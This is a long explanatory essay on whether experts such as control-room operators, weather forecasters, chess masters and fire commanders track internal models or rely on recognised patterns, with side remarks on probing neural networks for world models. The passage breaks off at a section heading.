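# Internal models in expert judgement: the evidence, and what it means for checking experts and AI systems

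## What it means to track an internal model

An internal model is a structure inside a person or a system whose parts stand for parts of some domain, and that can be used to work out what would happen in that domain. A sailor's sense of where the tide will carry the boat and a chess player's grasp of what the opponent is planning may both be internal models. In papers on artificial intelligence (AI), the usual term is "world model". Psychologists and engineers have used the idea since the 1940s to explain how people judge situations they can only partly see. Other researchers doubt that experts need internal models. Some hold that experts recognise familiar patterns, some that experts weigh a few visible signs inconsistently, and some that skilled action involves no internal model at all.

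The dispute matters to non-experts who depend on experts. If a surgeon keeps a running estimate of a patient's blood loss, a colleague can ask for the figure and compare it with a measurement. If the surgeon judges from experience by how the patient looks, there may be no figure to check, and the colleague has to look at the surgeon's past results instead. People who rely on AI systems face a similar choice between checking a system's internal estimates and checking its past results.

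The modern idea of an internal model goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. *The Nature of Explanation* (Craik, 1943) uses the example of Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that combines oscillations of several frequencies to give the height of the tide. The machine is a model because it has a "similar relation-structure" to the tides, meaning that it works the same way in the respects that matter, even though it looks nothing like the sea. Craik suggested that brains do something comparable by translating outside events into internal symbols, working from those symbols to others, and translating the result back into an expectation about the world. An engineer can then test a bridge in thought, which is cheaper than building one and sending a train across. Craik presented this as a hypothesis and conceded that every working model must break down somewhere,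 since it differs from the thing it imitates.

### A leaking tank and two operators

Suppose a pipe feeds 10 litres of water a minute into a tank. According to the plant's figures, the machinery downstream draws off 8, so the tank should gain 2 litres a minute. But a joint under the tank leaks 3 litres a minute out of sight, so the tank loses 1. The operator has a gauge that shows how much water the tank holds and a reserve valve that lets in more.

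The leak is part of the hidden state, the facts about a situation that matter to the task but that nobody can observe directly. The gauge reading is a cue, an observable feature that someone uses as a sign of something else.

Operator A follows the rule "open the valve when the level is low". This rule is a policy, which determines what a person or system does based on what they observe. A policy may be explicit or learned. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives a formal version in which a policy may depend on the entire history of observations and actions. Operator A's policy depends only on the latest reading.

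Operator B also has a policy, but arrives at each action by way of an estimate of the leak. B starts by assuming no leak. Each minute B predicts how the level will change, looks at the gauge, and corrects the estimate by half the prediction error:

new estimate = old estimate + ½ × (predicted change − observed change)

| Minute | Predicted change | Observed change | Prediction error | New leak estimate |
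|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | +0.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | −0.25 | −1 | 0.75 | 2.63 |
| 4 | −0.63 | −1 | 0.38 | 2.81 |

The estimate closes half of the remaining gap each minute and settles towards 3. Keeping an estimate of the hidden state and correcting it as new observations arrive is called tracking, and engineers call the general method filtering. Zhu describes a filter as alternating between a prediction step, which uses knowledge of how the system changes, and an update step, which brings in the new observation. A full filter keeps a probability for every possible state, while B keeps a single number. The Kalman filter, the classical version for simple systems with random noise, also calculates the size of each correction from the amount of noise, while B always corrects by half the gap.

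On an ordinary day, the two operators may be impossible to tell apart. If both open the reserve valve when the gauge reads 100 litres, the plant's log will show the valve opening at the same times, whoever is on shift.

The two operators behave differently when the gauge goes blank for ten minutes. Operator A's rule has no readings to use. Operator B can keep predicting without correcting and, knowing about the leak, expects the tank to lose 10 litres. Someone who trusted the plant's figures would expect it to gain 20. A stuck gauge is more misleading than a blank one. B would see no change where the model predicts a fall of 1 litre, and would cut the leak estimate from 3 to 2.5 and then to 2.25. Unless B's model also allowed for faulty gauges, the estimate would drift towards a wrong answer of 2.

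A and B also differ when someone shuts off the draw. B can predict that the level will rise by 7 litres a minute, because 10 flow in and 3 leak out. Running an internal model forward like this to see what an action would lead to is called mental simulation. A's rule covers only low levels, so A will learn of the rise from the gauge.

But A can use recognition, which means matching a situation to a stored pattern that brings a response or a judgement with it. After some years, A may have seen several slow falls that came with a damp floor, and may now think "bad joint" on seeing both and send for a fitter. A might well find the leak before B has finished the arithmetic, but the stored pattern need not contain anything about how fast the tank will fill once the draw stops.

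"Tracking" also has a weaker sense. In Butterfill's lecture notes *The Question*, a process tracks something if the way the process unfolds depends on that thing, and not just by accident. By this standard Operator A tracks the leak, because the leak lowers the level and the low level triggers the rule. A float valve in a cistern would also qualify. Butterfill points out that an animal could track which foods are toxic with a model of the world that includes only smells. The stronger sense, which requires an estimate, is closer to the one in John Wentworth's essay *What Are You Tracking In Your Head?* (2022). His examples include a machine's internal state and a future reader's confusion, and he guesses that this kind of tracking makes up much of real-world expertise.

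### The same difference in control rooms

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City fed liquid into a 170-foot tower for three hours without letting any out. The explosion and fire that followed killed 15 people and injured 180. The tower's level transmitter measured only a five-foot span near the bottom. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, the liquid normally stood at 6½ feet but had reached 158 feet shortly before the accident without the operators knowing.

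Operators could have estimated the level without the transmitter. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes the "material balance", the same arithmetic Operator B uses, in which an operator compares the flow in with the flow out to work out how much liquid is building up. The start-up procedure neither told operators to do this nor explained how. Working without it had become normal, and in 15 of the last 19 start-ups, including the fatal one, the liquid rose above the transmitter's range. The Board also found a miscalibrated transmitter, tired staff and a poor handover between shifts, so the calculation alone might not have prevented the disaster. But the earlier start-ups show that a way of working can pass for competent for a long time even when the people using it don't know the hidden state.

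One experiment came closer to comparing A with B directly. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000), in *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, taught 25 volunteers to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system in which oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure, temperature and humidity affect one another. Thirteen learned fixed procedures for dealing with each fault. The other twelve learned how the parts interact, and their instructor kept asking them to predict what a fault would do. The researchers tested both groups straight after training and again eight months later.

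Across both sessions, cabin conditions were out of range 4.6% of the time under the procedure-trained operators and 3.7% under the system-trained ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The groups also did not differ significantly on unfamiliar faults, although the researchers had predicted that they would. Yet the operators' mental models and ways of working did differ. In the first session, the system-trained group made more than twice as many manual adjustments. After the eight-month gap, the procedure-trained group took 43% longer to identify faults, while the other group's times hardly changed. Only 17 people returned for the second session and were included in the analysis, so the study could have missed a real difference in control. Still, the cabin readings alone would not have shown most of what the training had changed.

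### Four questions about one expert

People discussing expertise often treat four questions as one: whether an expert has an internal model, whether the expert uses it while judging, whether it is accurate, and whether the expert can report it. The answers can differ for the same person. An operator may have learned the physics of tanks at college but go by the low-level rule on every shift, believe a leak is twice its real size, and explain all of this fluently.

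Success at the task is weak evidence that someone has a model. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) note that a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a stored table of move sequences, and that crediting such a program with a model of the game would be unhelpful. Some theorists have tried to prove that competent agents must contain models, but their theorems depend on which tasks the agent must do well. Better evidence comes from cases that a stored table is unlikely to cover, such as the blank gauge or the closed draw.

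With an AI system, researchers can also look inside. They often use a probe, a small model trained to read a given quantity from the internal activity of a neural network. Li and colleagues turn this practice into a definition. Let *w* be the state of the world, α(*w*) the data that the network receives about it, and *f*(α(*w*)) the internal activity that the data produce. The network contains a world model if some simple function *g* reads from that activity the same thing that a simple description φ of the world would give:

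*g*(*f*(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*)

For the tank, α(*w*) is the series of gauge readings, φ(*w*) is the true leak of 3 litres a minute, and *g* is the probe. The function *g* has to be simple because a complicated one could calculate the leak itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network. Under the definition, a model also counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function can calculate the same quantity directly from the data. The tank fails this condition because the leak equals 2 minus the change between one gauge reading and the next. Finding the leak inside a network that had seen the gauge log would therefore not be a significant discovery. The definition is also weaker than that of a full internal model, because it covers the present state of the world but not the consequences of an action.

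A system can carry information without using it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, found that neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists apply the word "representation" both to states that merely carry information and to states that the system acts on. To find out whether an expert uses a model, someone has to change the model and see whether the judgement changes too. Suppose the tank holds 115 litres when the gauge goes blank, and a colleague has falsely told Operator B that the leak has grown to 5 litres a minute. If B is using the estimate, B will open the reserve valve after 5 minutes, when the tank should be down to 100 litres, instead of after 15. If B still opens it after 15 minutes, B is not using the estimate.

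Researchers can do the same to a network by altering its internal activity. Li and colleagues describe a 2017 case in which a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews had one artificial neuron that varied with the writer's mood. The network produced negative text when researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (2026) labels evidence "present-only" when a probe can recover a quantity and "causal-use" when interventions also change the output in the expected way. Systems can also use information to different degrees. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) distinguishes a system that uses location information to tell places apart from one that uses it to work out routes. Operator B does the equivalent of working out routes when predicting what will happen if the draw stops.

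A model can be present and in use but still be wrong. If B's estimate were always double the true leak, it would rise and fall in perfect step with the leak, and an observer could recover the true figure by halving it, but B would still run the tank badly. Baker and colleagues make this point with the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image. The person's eyes take in as much information as before, but the hand reaches to the wrong side. Errors in the model's structure can be harder to spot. Suppose there is no leak and the machinery draws 11 litres a minute, not the 8 that B assumes. Every gauge reading would be the same, and B would still infer a leak of 3. The mistake would show only when someone shut off the draw and the level rose by 10 a minute instead of the 7 B expected. Testing a model's accuracy therefore requires comparing its estimates with the truth where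 someone can measure it, and checking its predictions under changed conditions, because even a wrong model can predict well for a long time under the usual ones.

Testing whether experts can report their models requires comparing what they say with independent signs of what they are doing. Sauer and colleagues watched how operators handled the hardest faults, and also had them think aloud and answer questions such as what happens to the cabin temperature when nitrogen flows in. An operator may answer correctly from a manual that plays no part in their work, or may use a good estimate to time an adjustment well without being able to explain it. *What Are You Tracking In Your Head?* takes the optimistic view that people can usually say what they are tracking when asked.

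One person can combine the methods of Operator A and Operator B. They may follow the rule all week and do the arithmetic only when the gauge fails, or recognise a familiar fault and then simulate the repair before trying it. Neural networks can combine methods too. Li and colleagues cite work finding that a network trained on the board game Othello contains a model of the board but still relies on brittle rules of thumb for some of its predictions. All four views of expertise can allow for such mixtures, but they disagree about which part accounts for most of an expert's performance.

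## The case that experts track a model

John Wentworth's essay *What Are You Tracking In Your Head?* makes an unusually large claim for tracking. Wentworth thinks most real-world expertise plausibly consists of "illegible skills", which are hard to teach by explanation because they have become so habitual that even a teacher may not notice them. The essay suggests that most of the value of these skills comes from keeping extra information in mind while working, usually an estimate of some hidden state. An onlooker sees the expert's actions but not the estimate, and the expert may not be aware of it either.

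Even if both guesses are right, tracking might not be the largest part of expertise. If illegible skills made up 60% of expertise and tracking provided 60% of their value, tracking would account for 36% of expertise.

### What experts might be tracking

Wentworth's dozen examples include both the internal state of a machine, such as Operator B's tank, and the state of mind of a future reader. A writer may know what a technical term means and still have to remember that the reader has not met it yet. Much like Operator B when the gauge goes blank, the writer has to estimate what the reader knows with no reader there to correct the estimate, and may learn only months later, from a puzzled email, that it was wrong.

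Programmers can keep a Fermi estimate of how long an algorithm will take to run, a rough calculation meant to get the number of zeros right. Suppose a program has to find duplicates among a million customer records. Comparing every record with every other takes about 500 billion comparisons, or nearly an hour and a half at 100 million a second. Sorting the records first takes about 20 million comparisons and puts the duplicates next to each other, so the whole job takes less than a second. A programmer who keeps the estimate up to date will see the problem while writing the slow version, rather than when the program fails to finish.

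The essay's fullest example comes from the physicist Richard Feynman, who followed mathematicians' explanations of a theorem by inventing an object that met each condition as they stated it. A set became a ball, two disjoint sets (sets with no members in common) became two balls, and the balls changed colour or grew hair as the mathematicians added conditions. If the theorem wasn't true of the resulting hairy green ball, Feynman said "False!" The method works because a single counterexample refutes a general claim, but the listener has to choose a good example. Someone who hears "take any prime number" and thinks of 2 can reject "it must be odd" at once, while someone who thinks of 7 will miss the mistake.

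Readers of the essay added examples in the comments, including sterile technique in medicine. A surgeon remembers whether each object is sterile, and a sterile object stops being sterile when it touches one that is not. Two pairs of forceps can look identical when only one has brushed against a sleeve, so the surgeon can't tell which is safe by looking and must have kept track of what each one touched. Wentworth thinks teachers rarely tell people what to track, but medical training does so explicitly in this case.

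Another commenter described mentally simulating a knife slip by picturing a cloud around the blade that covers everywhere it could reach if it slipped at that moment. The cloud grows as the commenter presses harder, and the commenter notices when it includes something that shouldn't be cut. A novelist disagreed with the example of the future reader. When writing fiction, the novelist tracks a character's state of mind instead, and has found that forcing the character to follow the outline makes the story worse.

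These examples are of different kinds. The forceps have a hidden state in the strict sense. The running time of a program is unknown only until someone runs it, and Feynman's ball is a test case rather than an estimate. Wentworth also includes keeping track of units, such as metres and seconds, which anyone can work out from the page. So good evidence that operators track hidden faults would not show that mathematicians owe their skill to invented examples.

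### Learning from someone who tracks

Wentworth expects most readers to recognise a few of the examples as things they already do and value highly, and to find others only vaguely useful. The essay mainly advises readers to assume that the unfamiliar ones matter about as much as the familiar ones. It also recommends asking a mentor "what are you tracking in your head?" A student who asked Feynman how to catch mathematicians' errors might get no useful answer, because Feynman might assume that everybody pictures examples. If the student asked what he was tracking, he would describe the ball he was picturing. Mentors can also ask themselves this question, although how accurately experts can answer it is a separate question.

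*Improving extreme weather communication with cognitive psychology*, published by the Social Science Research Council, includes an anecdote about a briefing for emergency managers in the Pacific Northwest. The forecaster talked at length about the position of a low-pressure system but gave few wind speeds or directions. The forecaster had a complex three-dimensional mental model of the atmosphere, which made the winds obvious from the position of the low. Few of the listeners had the same model, and most did not really understand.

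Wentworth also expects tracking to depend on spare mental capacity. Someone who can barely follow a conversation has little attention left for the other person's unspoken worries. Wentworth therefore expects tracking to be especially worth learning for people with high general intelligence, and suggests that schools may neglect it because it is less useful to the average student. One commenter objected that tracking takes less effort with practice. If so, capacity would limit how many new things someone can learn to track at once, but an expert could track many familiar things with little strain.

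These conclusions all assume the hypothesis is true. Wentworth writes "I won't defend that claim much" and says the essay explores the idea rather than proving it. Psychologists and engineers have provided better support for the general view.

### Small-scale models

According to Craik, an organism that carries a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives, choose the best one and react to situations before they arise. The model needs to include the organism's own actions. Operator B can use a model of the leak to work out where the water is going, but B also needs to know what the reserve valve does in order to choose when to open it. But the usefulness of such a model does not prove that brains contain one, and Craik described the evidence from anatomy and electrophysiology as "scanty".

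The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird later developed the idea into a theory of reasoning. *What are mental models?*, an introduction, traces the theory to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. In 1896, Peirce proposed that people reason by forming a diagram of the premises and noticing relations in it that are not stated in the premises. Craik thought that people use models to anticipate and explain events but reason by verbal rules. In Johnson-Laird's theory, people use models for reasoning too. They imagine a situation in which the premises are true, read off a conclusion, and check whether another situation would fit the premises but not the conclusion.

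Suppose that a pump is to the left of a valve and the valve is to the left of a gauge. Only one arrangement fits, so the pump must be to the left of the gauge, although this isn't stated in either premise. Now suppose that the pump and the gauge are both to the left of the valve. Two arrangements fit, so we can't tell whether the pump or the gauge is further left. The theory predicts that people will make more mistakes when they have to consider more arrangements, and Johnson-Laird and Ruth Byrne found that they did in experiments with spatial puzzles. People can evidently build small models to solve such puzzles. But an expert at work seldom receives a few clear premises, so the puzzles are only indirect evidence about expertise.

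### Operators who arrive early

Evidence about working experts comes from industrial control rooms. Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that operators who control a plant by hand may come in a quarter to half an hour before they take over, to get a feel for the process. Reading the dials would take much less time. According to Bainbridge, the operators are making predictions and decisions that will be useful later, including decisions about their own future actions. For example, they might work out that a temperature is still rising because of a change on the last shift and will soon level off by itself.

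Bainbridge warned that when an automatic system fails, an operator who has only been monitoring it must act on minimal information, because building a fuller understanding takes time. Asking the operator to keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response for plants that can fail within seconds and without warning, because even an up-to-date estimate of the plant's state is useless then.

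The early arrivals fit well with the idea that experts track a model, but an operator who relied on recognition might also want half an hour to see how the readings were changing. Bainbridge reports that experienced operators move a plant's output to a new level smoothly, with as few adjustments as possible, while under inexperienced operators the output swings above and below the target. Experts can act without waiting for feedback, so they must have some expectation of how the plant will respond. That expectation could come from a model of the plant, but it could also come from well-practised timing that works only for familiar changes. Bainbridge's stronger evidence comes from research on training, which found that learning to recognise faults does not by itself prepare people to deal with unknown faults or choose the right correction.

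### Weather forecasters

Researchers have looked for internal models more directly in weather forecasting, where the hidden state is the condition of the whole atmosphere. Rautenhaus, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Visualization in Meteorology*, cite estimates that forecasters consult eight or more types of display even when the weather is not severe. One display usually doesn't show everything that matters, so forecasters have to combine several in their heads. Rautenhaus and colleagues write that forecasting results depend on the ability to envision "a dynamic mental model of the weather". Hoffman, LaDue and colleagues (2017), in *Minding the weather*, argue that human cognition is probably the most important component of forecasting accuracy and the least understood.

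*Turning pictures into numbers* (Trafton, 2000) analysed what expert forecasters did and said as they worked. The forecasters took mostly qualitative information from several charts, combined it into a qualitative mental model, and then generated numbers from that model. This is some evidence that forecasters don't simply copy figures from the display they trust most.

In *I don’t know what’s going on there*, Trickett, Trafton and colleagues went back to one of these forecasters, who had 16 years' experience and was preparing a briefing for a flight to Whidbey Island in Washington State. They counted the forecaster's spatial transformations, such as mentally moving a weather front or adding something the chart does not show. The forecaster made more of them in remarks that expressed uncertainty than in other remarks.

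In a second study, the researchers filmed two Navy forecasters and two brain-imaging researchers doing their usual work. The participants then watched one-minute clips of themselves and explained what they had and hadn't known at the time. One coder rated their uncertainty from these explanations. Spatial transformations in the original clips were coded separately, without access to the explanations. Of the 19 clips, 11 counted as uncertain and 5 as certain, and participants made the most spatial transformations in the uncertain ones. They did not open, close or adjust displays much more often when uncertain, so a general rise in activity does not explain the result.

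One of the forecasters had to decide whether to issue a high seas warning. One chart showed an area of high waves, but the winds did not fit, and another chart put the waves further south. The forecaster brought in an area of low pressure that was not on the chart, worked out where it had probably moved to, and shifted the waves south to match. This looks very much like tracking, because the forecaster estimated the position of something unseen and used it to correct what the chart showed. But the two studies covered only five people, and the researchers had to infer mental events from speech. They took a remark about rain that "sneaks down" as a sign that the speaker was moving the rain mentally, although a forecaster might use such a phrase out of habit.

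Jones and Joslyn's *The MURI Uncertainty Monitor (MUM)* found much less sign of internal models in four Navy forecasters observed at Whidbey Island itself. Few of the four went through a detectable stage of building a complex mental model of the atmosphere. Most relied on rules of thumb, such as forecasting strong southerly winds over the island when a weather system is approaching the coast. In a follow-up survey, forecasters kept to a fairly fixed routine, although the researchers had expected them to change it when the computer forecasts performed poorly.

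Working conditions may explain part of the difference. The forecaster preparing the flight briefing had two hours and used less than 50 minutes. The four at Whidbey Island worked to a deadline while handling phone calls and visitors, and Jones and Joslyn suspect that these forecasters avoided the methods that put most strain on working memory. If so, forecasters can build a mental model but often work without one. Still, all four made some effort to judge how much to trust the computer forecasts, mostly by comparing them mentally with other sources. Another possible explanation is that a forecaster who kept a mental model up to date all day might show no separate stage of building it.

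Skill seems to matter too. *Facilitating the Self-Directed Learning Efforts of Professional Meteorologists* (LaDue and Cohen, 2018) summarises earlier research in which the best forecasters used dynamic mental models of weather systems and were also highly skilled at pattern recognition. In one of the studies, only two of the military forecasters had reached that level. A table in a conference presentation by LaDue (2013) compares forecasters at different levels of skill. Their scores for organising and explaining weather information were 5.0, 2.8 and 1.5, but their scores for using visual mental representations when discussing their work were 1.2, 1.2 and 0.2, so the second measure did not separate two of the levels.

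### What the view predicts

If experts track an internal model, they should make good guesses about things they cannot see. Operator B should be able to estimate the leak closely, and a forecaster should be able to place a low missing from the chart.

They should also be surprised when their model's predictions fail. Operator B expects the tank to lose 1 litre a minute, so a steady level should prompt B to ask what has changed. Operator A, who only watches for a low level, has no reason to find a steady one odd.

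Experts with a model should be able to give sensible answers to "what if" questions, including ones about actions nobody has tried. Fire commanders appear to do something similar when they imagine how an order would turn out before giving it. The answers can be imperfect but should change in the right direction when the questioner changes the situation.

Finally, an expert who tracks a model should recover slowly from an interruption. If Operator B forgets the leak estimate and starts again from zero, it will take four minutes to get within 0.2 litres a minute of the true figure. Operator A can resume at once by looking at the gauge. The delay should be longest where the current display shows least about the hidden state, as it may be for air traffic controllers who have lost what they call "the picture". Slow recovery alone would be weak evidence, because an interruption also disrupts someone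 halfway through a checklist. It would be stronger evidence if the expert was also good at guessing unseen quantities and answering unfamiliar "what if" questions.

The claim that tracking is the main component of expertise is much harder to support. Wentworth chose the examples from personal experience, and commenters added things they had noticed themselves doing. This method misses mental work that happens too quickly or automatically to notice, which could include a good deal of recognition. Skills that need no tracking also get little attention, though one commenter asked about such tasks and suggested feeding livestock. After retracing the solution to a polynomial problem in the comments, Wentworth conceded a point to the rival idea that expertise is a "bag of tricks".

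An expert may also track something accurately without needing it to perform well. To find out how much tracking contributes, researchers would have to measure how far performance falls when experts lose their estimate of the hidden state but keep their other knowledge. They would then have to compare this with the fall when familiar patterns no longer help. Trickett and colleagues counted how often forecasters moved weather systems in their heads, but did not measure whether this made the forecasts more accurate.

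## The case that experts recognise stored patterns

The polynomial problem that illustrates the "bag of tricks" is to find what happens to the roots, the values of *x* that make a polynomial equal zero, when someone reverses the order of its coefficients. A written expert solution starts with examples. The polynomial *x*² + 5*x* + 6 factorises into (*x* + 2)(*x* + 3), so its roots are −2 and −3. Reversing the coefficients gives 6*x*² + 5*x* + 1, or (2*x* + 1)(3*x* + 1), with roots −1/2 and −1/3. Each root seems to become its reciprocal, and the solver can test this on more examples before looking for a proof.

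Wentworth needed only a few seconds, because the problem called up a known trick, which is to divide the polynomial by its highest power of *x*:

(*x*² + 5*x* + 6) ÷ *x*² = 1 + 5(1/*x*) + 6(1/*x*)²

The right-hand side is the reversed polynomial with 1/*x* in place of *x*. If −2 is a root of the original polynomial, −1/2 must be a root of the reversed one. The same argument works for polynomials of any length, as long as the root isn't zero. Someone who remembers the trick doesn't have to invent or test an example.

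The psychologist Herbert Simon thought that much expertise works by recognising stored patterns. According to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), he defined intuition as the recognition of patterns stored in memory. He developed this view with William Chase, and later with Fernand Gobet, mostly by studying chess players.

### Five seconds at a chessboard

In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed players a position from a chess game they had not seen, gave them a few seconds to look at it, then asked them to set it up from memory. *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998) reports that a grandmaster got 93% of the pieces right and the weakest player barely half. Yet de Groot had found no clear difference in how many moves strong and weak players considered when choosing a move.

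Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each had five seconds to look at a board. When the position came from the middle of a real game and had about 25 pieces, the master put about 16 on the right squares, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. The researchers then scattered the pieces at random. All three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions, and the master's advantage vanished, so the master evidently did not have a better memory in general.

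Chase and Simon proposed that the master remembers groups of pieces, which they called chunks. A master has seen a castled king with the rook beside it and three pawns in front so often that these five pieces are remembered as one chunk. If people can hold about five chunks at once, a master whose chunks contain four or five pieces each can remember more than 20 pieces, while a beginner who sees every piece separately can remember only about five.

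To find out where one chunk ended and the next began, Chase and Simon also asked the players to copy a position that stayed in view. The players glanced at the board, put down a few pieces, and glanced again. The gaps between pieces placed after a single glance seldom exceeded two seconds, so the researchers treated longer pauses in the memory test as boundaries between chunks. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other were much more likely to attack or defend one another, stand on neighbouring squares, or share a colour or type.

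Stronger chess players recall even random boards slightly better than weaker players do, contrary to what became the textbook finding. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 comparisons and found that the strongest group beat the weakest in 12 of them. Chase and Simon's own study was the exception. Players rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale, which is based on players' results, recall about one more piece from a random board and about five more from a real one. Most of the studies had too few players to detect such a small effect on random boards.

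This correction supports the recognition view. A random position will sometimes contain two or three pieces in a familiar arrangement by chance, and a master who knows more patterns should notice more of them. Masters who remembered only the overall meaning of a position would have no advantage on random positions, which have none. *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* reports the same small advantage in other fields and makes the same argument.

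Chess masters' large advantage in remembering real positions is weaker evidence for recognition than their speed. A player who works out what each side is planning would also remember a real position more easily than a random one, because the pieces are where they are for a reason. Gobet describes masters who placed about 70% of the pieces correctly after seeing a full board for one second, which leaves very little time to work out either side's plans.

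Remembering a position and playing it well are also different skills. In Chase and Simon's theory, they are connected because a chunk can bring a promising move to mind, much as a damp floor and a falling gauge make Operator A think of a bad joint. The player may still have to check the move by looking ahead. *Chess Players’ Thinking Revisited* (Gobet, 1998) found that masters look somewhat further ahead on average than weaker players.

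### How many patterns?

Kahneman and Klein give the usual estimate, that a chess master can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Nobody has counted these patterns, and Gobet traces the number to a computer program that Simon and Kevin Gilmartin published in 1973. The program identified chunks by running a series of tests, in which each result determined the next test. Its recall of positions was better than a good amateur's but worse than a master's. Simon and Gilmartin calculated how many more patterns it would need to match the best players and got a range of 10,000 to 100,000, and the figure of 50,000 comes from the middle of that range.

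Simon and Chase pointed out that a competent English speaker knows a similar number of words, and that learning so many patterns would take at least ten years. But the theory also assumes that a player can learn a new chunk in about eight seconds, so learning 50,000 chunks would take about 111 hours. Even if players forget most of what they see and have to relearn it many times, something else must take up the rest of the ten years. Gobet argues that players also have to learn what to do when they recognise a chunk, how chunks are connected, and a larger kind of pattern called a template.

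### Templates

Simon and Gobet introduced templates because chunks alone could not explain how well masters remember. The original theory said that players keep a list of familiar chunks in short-term memory, because five seconds is too short to learn many new ones. Any new task should then quickly push the list out of memory. Neil Charness tested this in 1976 by giving players something else to do for 30 seconds before they rebuilt the board. Their performance fell by only 6 to 8%, and even looking for the best move in a different position did little harm. Masters can also look at four or five boards in a row and then rebuild all of them fairly well.

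A template is a chunk with slots. Its core contains the pieces that hardly change in a certain type of position, and its slots hold the details that vary, such as the square of a particular knight, a likely next move or a plan of attack. A slot may have a default value, which players assume until they see otherwise on the board. Gobet estimates that filling a slot takes about one second, compared with eight for learning a new chunk, so a master can record several details of a position during a five-second look. *Five Seconds or Sixty?* tested CHREST, a computer program that uses both chunks and templates. Templates helped the program reproduce masters' recall after brief looks, and many ordinary chunks helped it reproduce their small advantage on random boards.

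A filled template begins to resemble a small internal model. Its slots stand for parts of the position, and a default value is a guess about something the player has not checked yet. Replacing the default with what is on the board is close to tracking. Suppose Operator A's "bad joint" pattern has a slot for the size of the leak, with a default of 3 litres a minute. If A replaces the default with today's figure from the gauge, A has an estimate of the hidden state, as Operator B does.

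The remaining difference is what A can do with the figure. If the template only prompts A to send for a fitter, it is a pattern with a response attached. If A can also use the figure as Operator B does, to predict what happens when the draw stops, A is using an internal model, whatever psychologists call it. Some versions of template theory come closer to this second case. *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* proposes that templates help players look ahead by restoring details that fade from the imagined board and by letting players think from one type of position to another, as well as move by move.

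### Fire commanders

Gary Klein applied the idea of recognition from chess to emergencies. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents they had handled. The researchers had expected commanders in a hurry to compare just two options, but most commanders did not remember comparing any. ShadowBox Training, Klein's own company, reports in *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* that one chief told Klein "I don't make decisions" and claimed to follow a protocol, then admitted that it wasn't written down.

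The interviews covered 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently. At 127 of them, the commander treated the situation as a typical case and did what is usual in such cases. Commanders seldom recalled a particular past fire. In one exception, an officer saw a billboard above a burning building, remembered another that had fallen off a roof, and moved the crowd back.

Klein and colleagues summarised what the commanders did in the recognition-primed decision model, which has four steps:

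1. The commander recognises the situation as typical. This brings to mind what can be achieved, which cues to watch, what should happen next and what people usually do.
2. The commander takes the usual response as the first option, without listing alternatives.
3. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying it out.
4. If it seems to work, the commander gives the order. If it nearly works, the commander adjusts it, and if it can't be fixed, the commander tries the next most typical response.

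A commander can recognise the situation and think of the usual response using stored patterns alone. Imagining how the response would play out is mental simulation, which requires an internal model of the building, the equipment or the person in danger. Adjusting the response usually requires the model too, because the commander has to work out whether the change would remove the problem.

In one rescue, the commander went through all four steps in less than a minute. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a road sign on a highway overpass, and two firefighters were holding on to her. The commander first considered the standard rescue harness, which fastens at the front, but imagined turning her over to put it on and saw that this would endanger her and the crew. A strap, another standard device, had the same drawback, and the commander could not think of a simple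 enough way to use it differently. The commander then thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind with a single buckle. The commander had never used one this way, but imagined doing so and found that it worked.

The belt turned out to be too big because manufacturers size ladder belts to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat. The woman slipped through it, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander had used an internal model that left out her size. Recognition had also failed. The commander realised afterwards that tying a rope around her wrists would have been simpler, but rope was no longer a standard rescue tool and had not come to mind.

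Some of what Klein and colleagues counted as recognition also looks like tracking. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) again describes a fire in a four-storey apartment building, where flames were climbing a laundry chute. The commander sent crews with hoses to get above the fire, but they were too late. The commander then saw smoke under the roof, worked out that the fire must have reached the fourth floor and spread along the corridor to the front, and ordered a search for residents. Nobody had seen the fire in that corridor. The commander had corrected an estimate of where the fire was, and could tell from the new estimate what kind of situation this had become.

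A lieutenant's crew sprayed water on what seemed to be the centre of a house fire, but it had little effect, and the room was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. The lieutenant had no idea what was going on, but ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. The lieutenant credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues think the cues did not fit the usual pattern, in which heat, noise and the effect of water go together. If they are right, experts can be surprised at the right moment without an internal model of what is wrong, so surprise is weaker evidence for tracking than it first appears.

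The 127 cases show that commanders seldom remember comparing options, but not how often they used an internal model. Someone with a very good estimate of where a fire is going may also see only one sensible thing to do. The interviews relied on memory, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives themselves. The figure of about 80% includes trivial decisions. In a later study of non-routine decisions, recognition accounted for 58% of expert commanders' decisions and 46% of novices'.

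### The sugar factory

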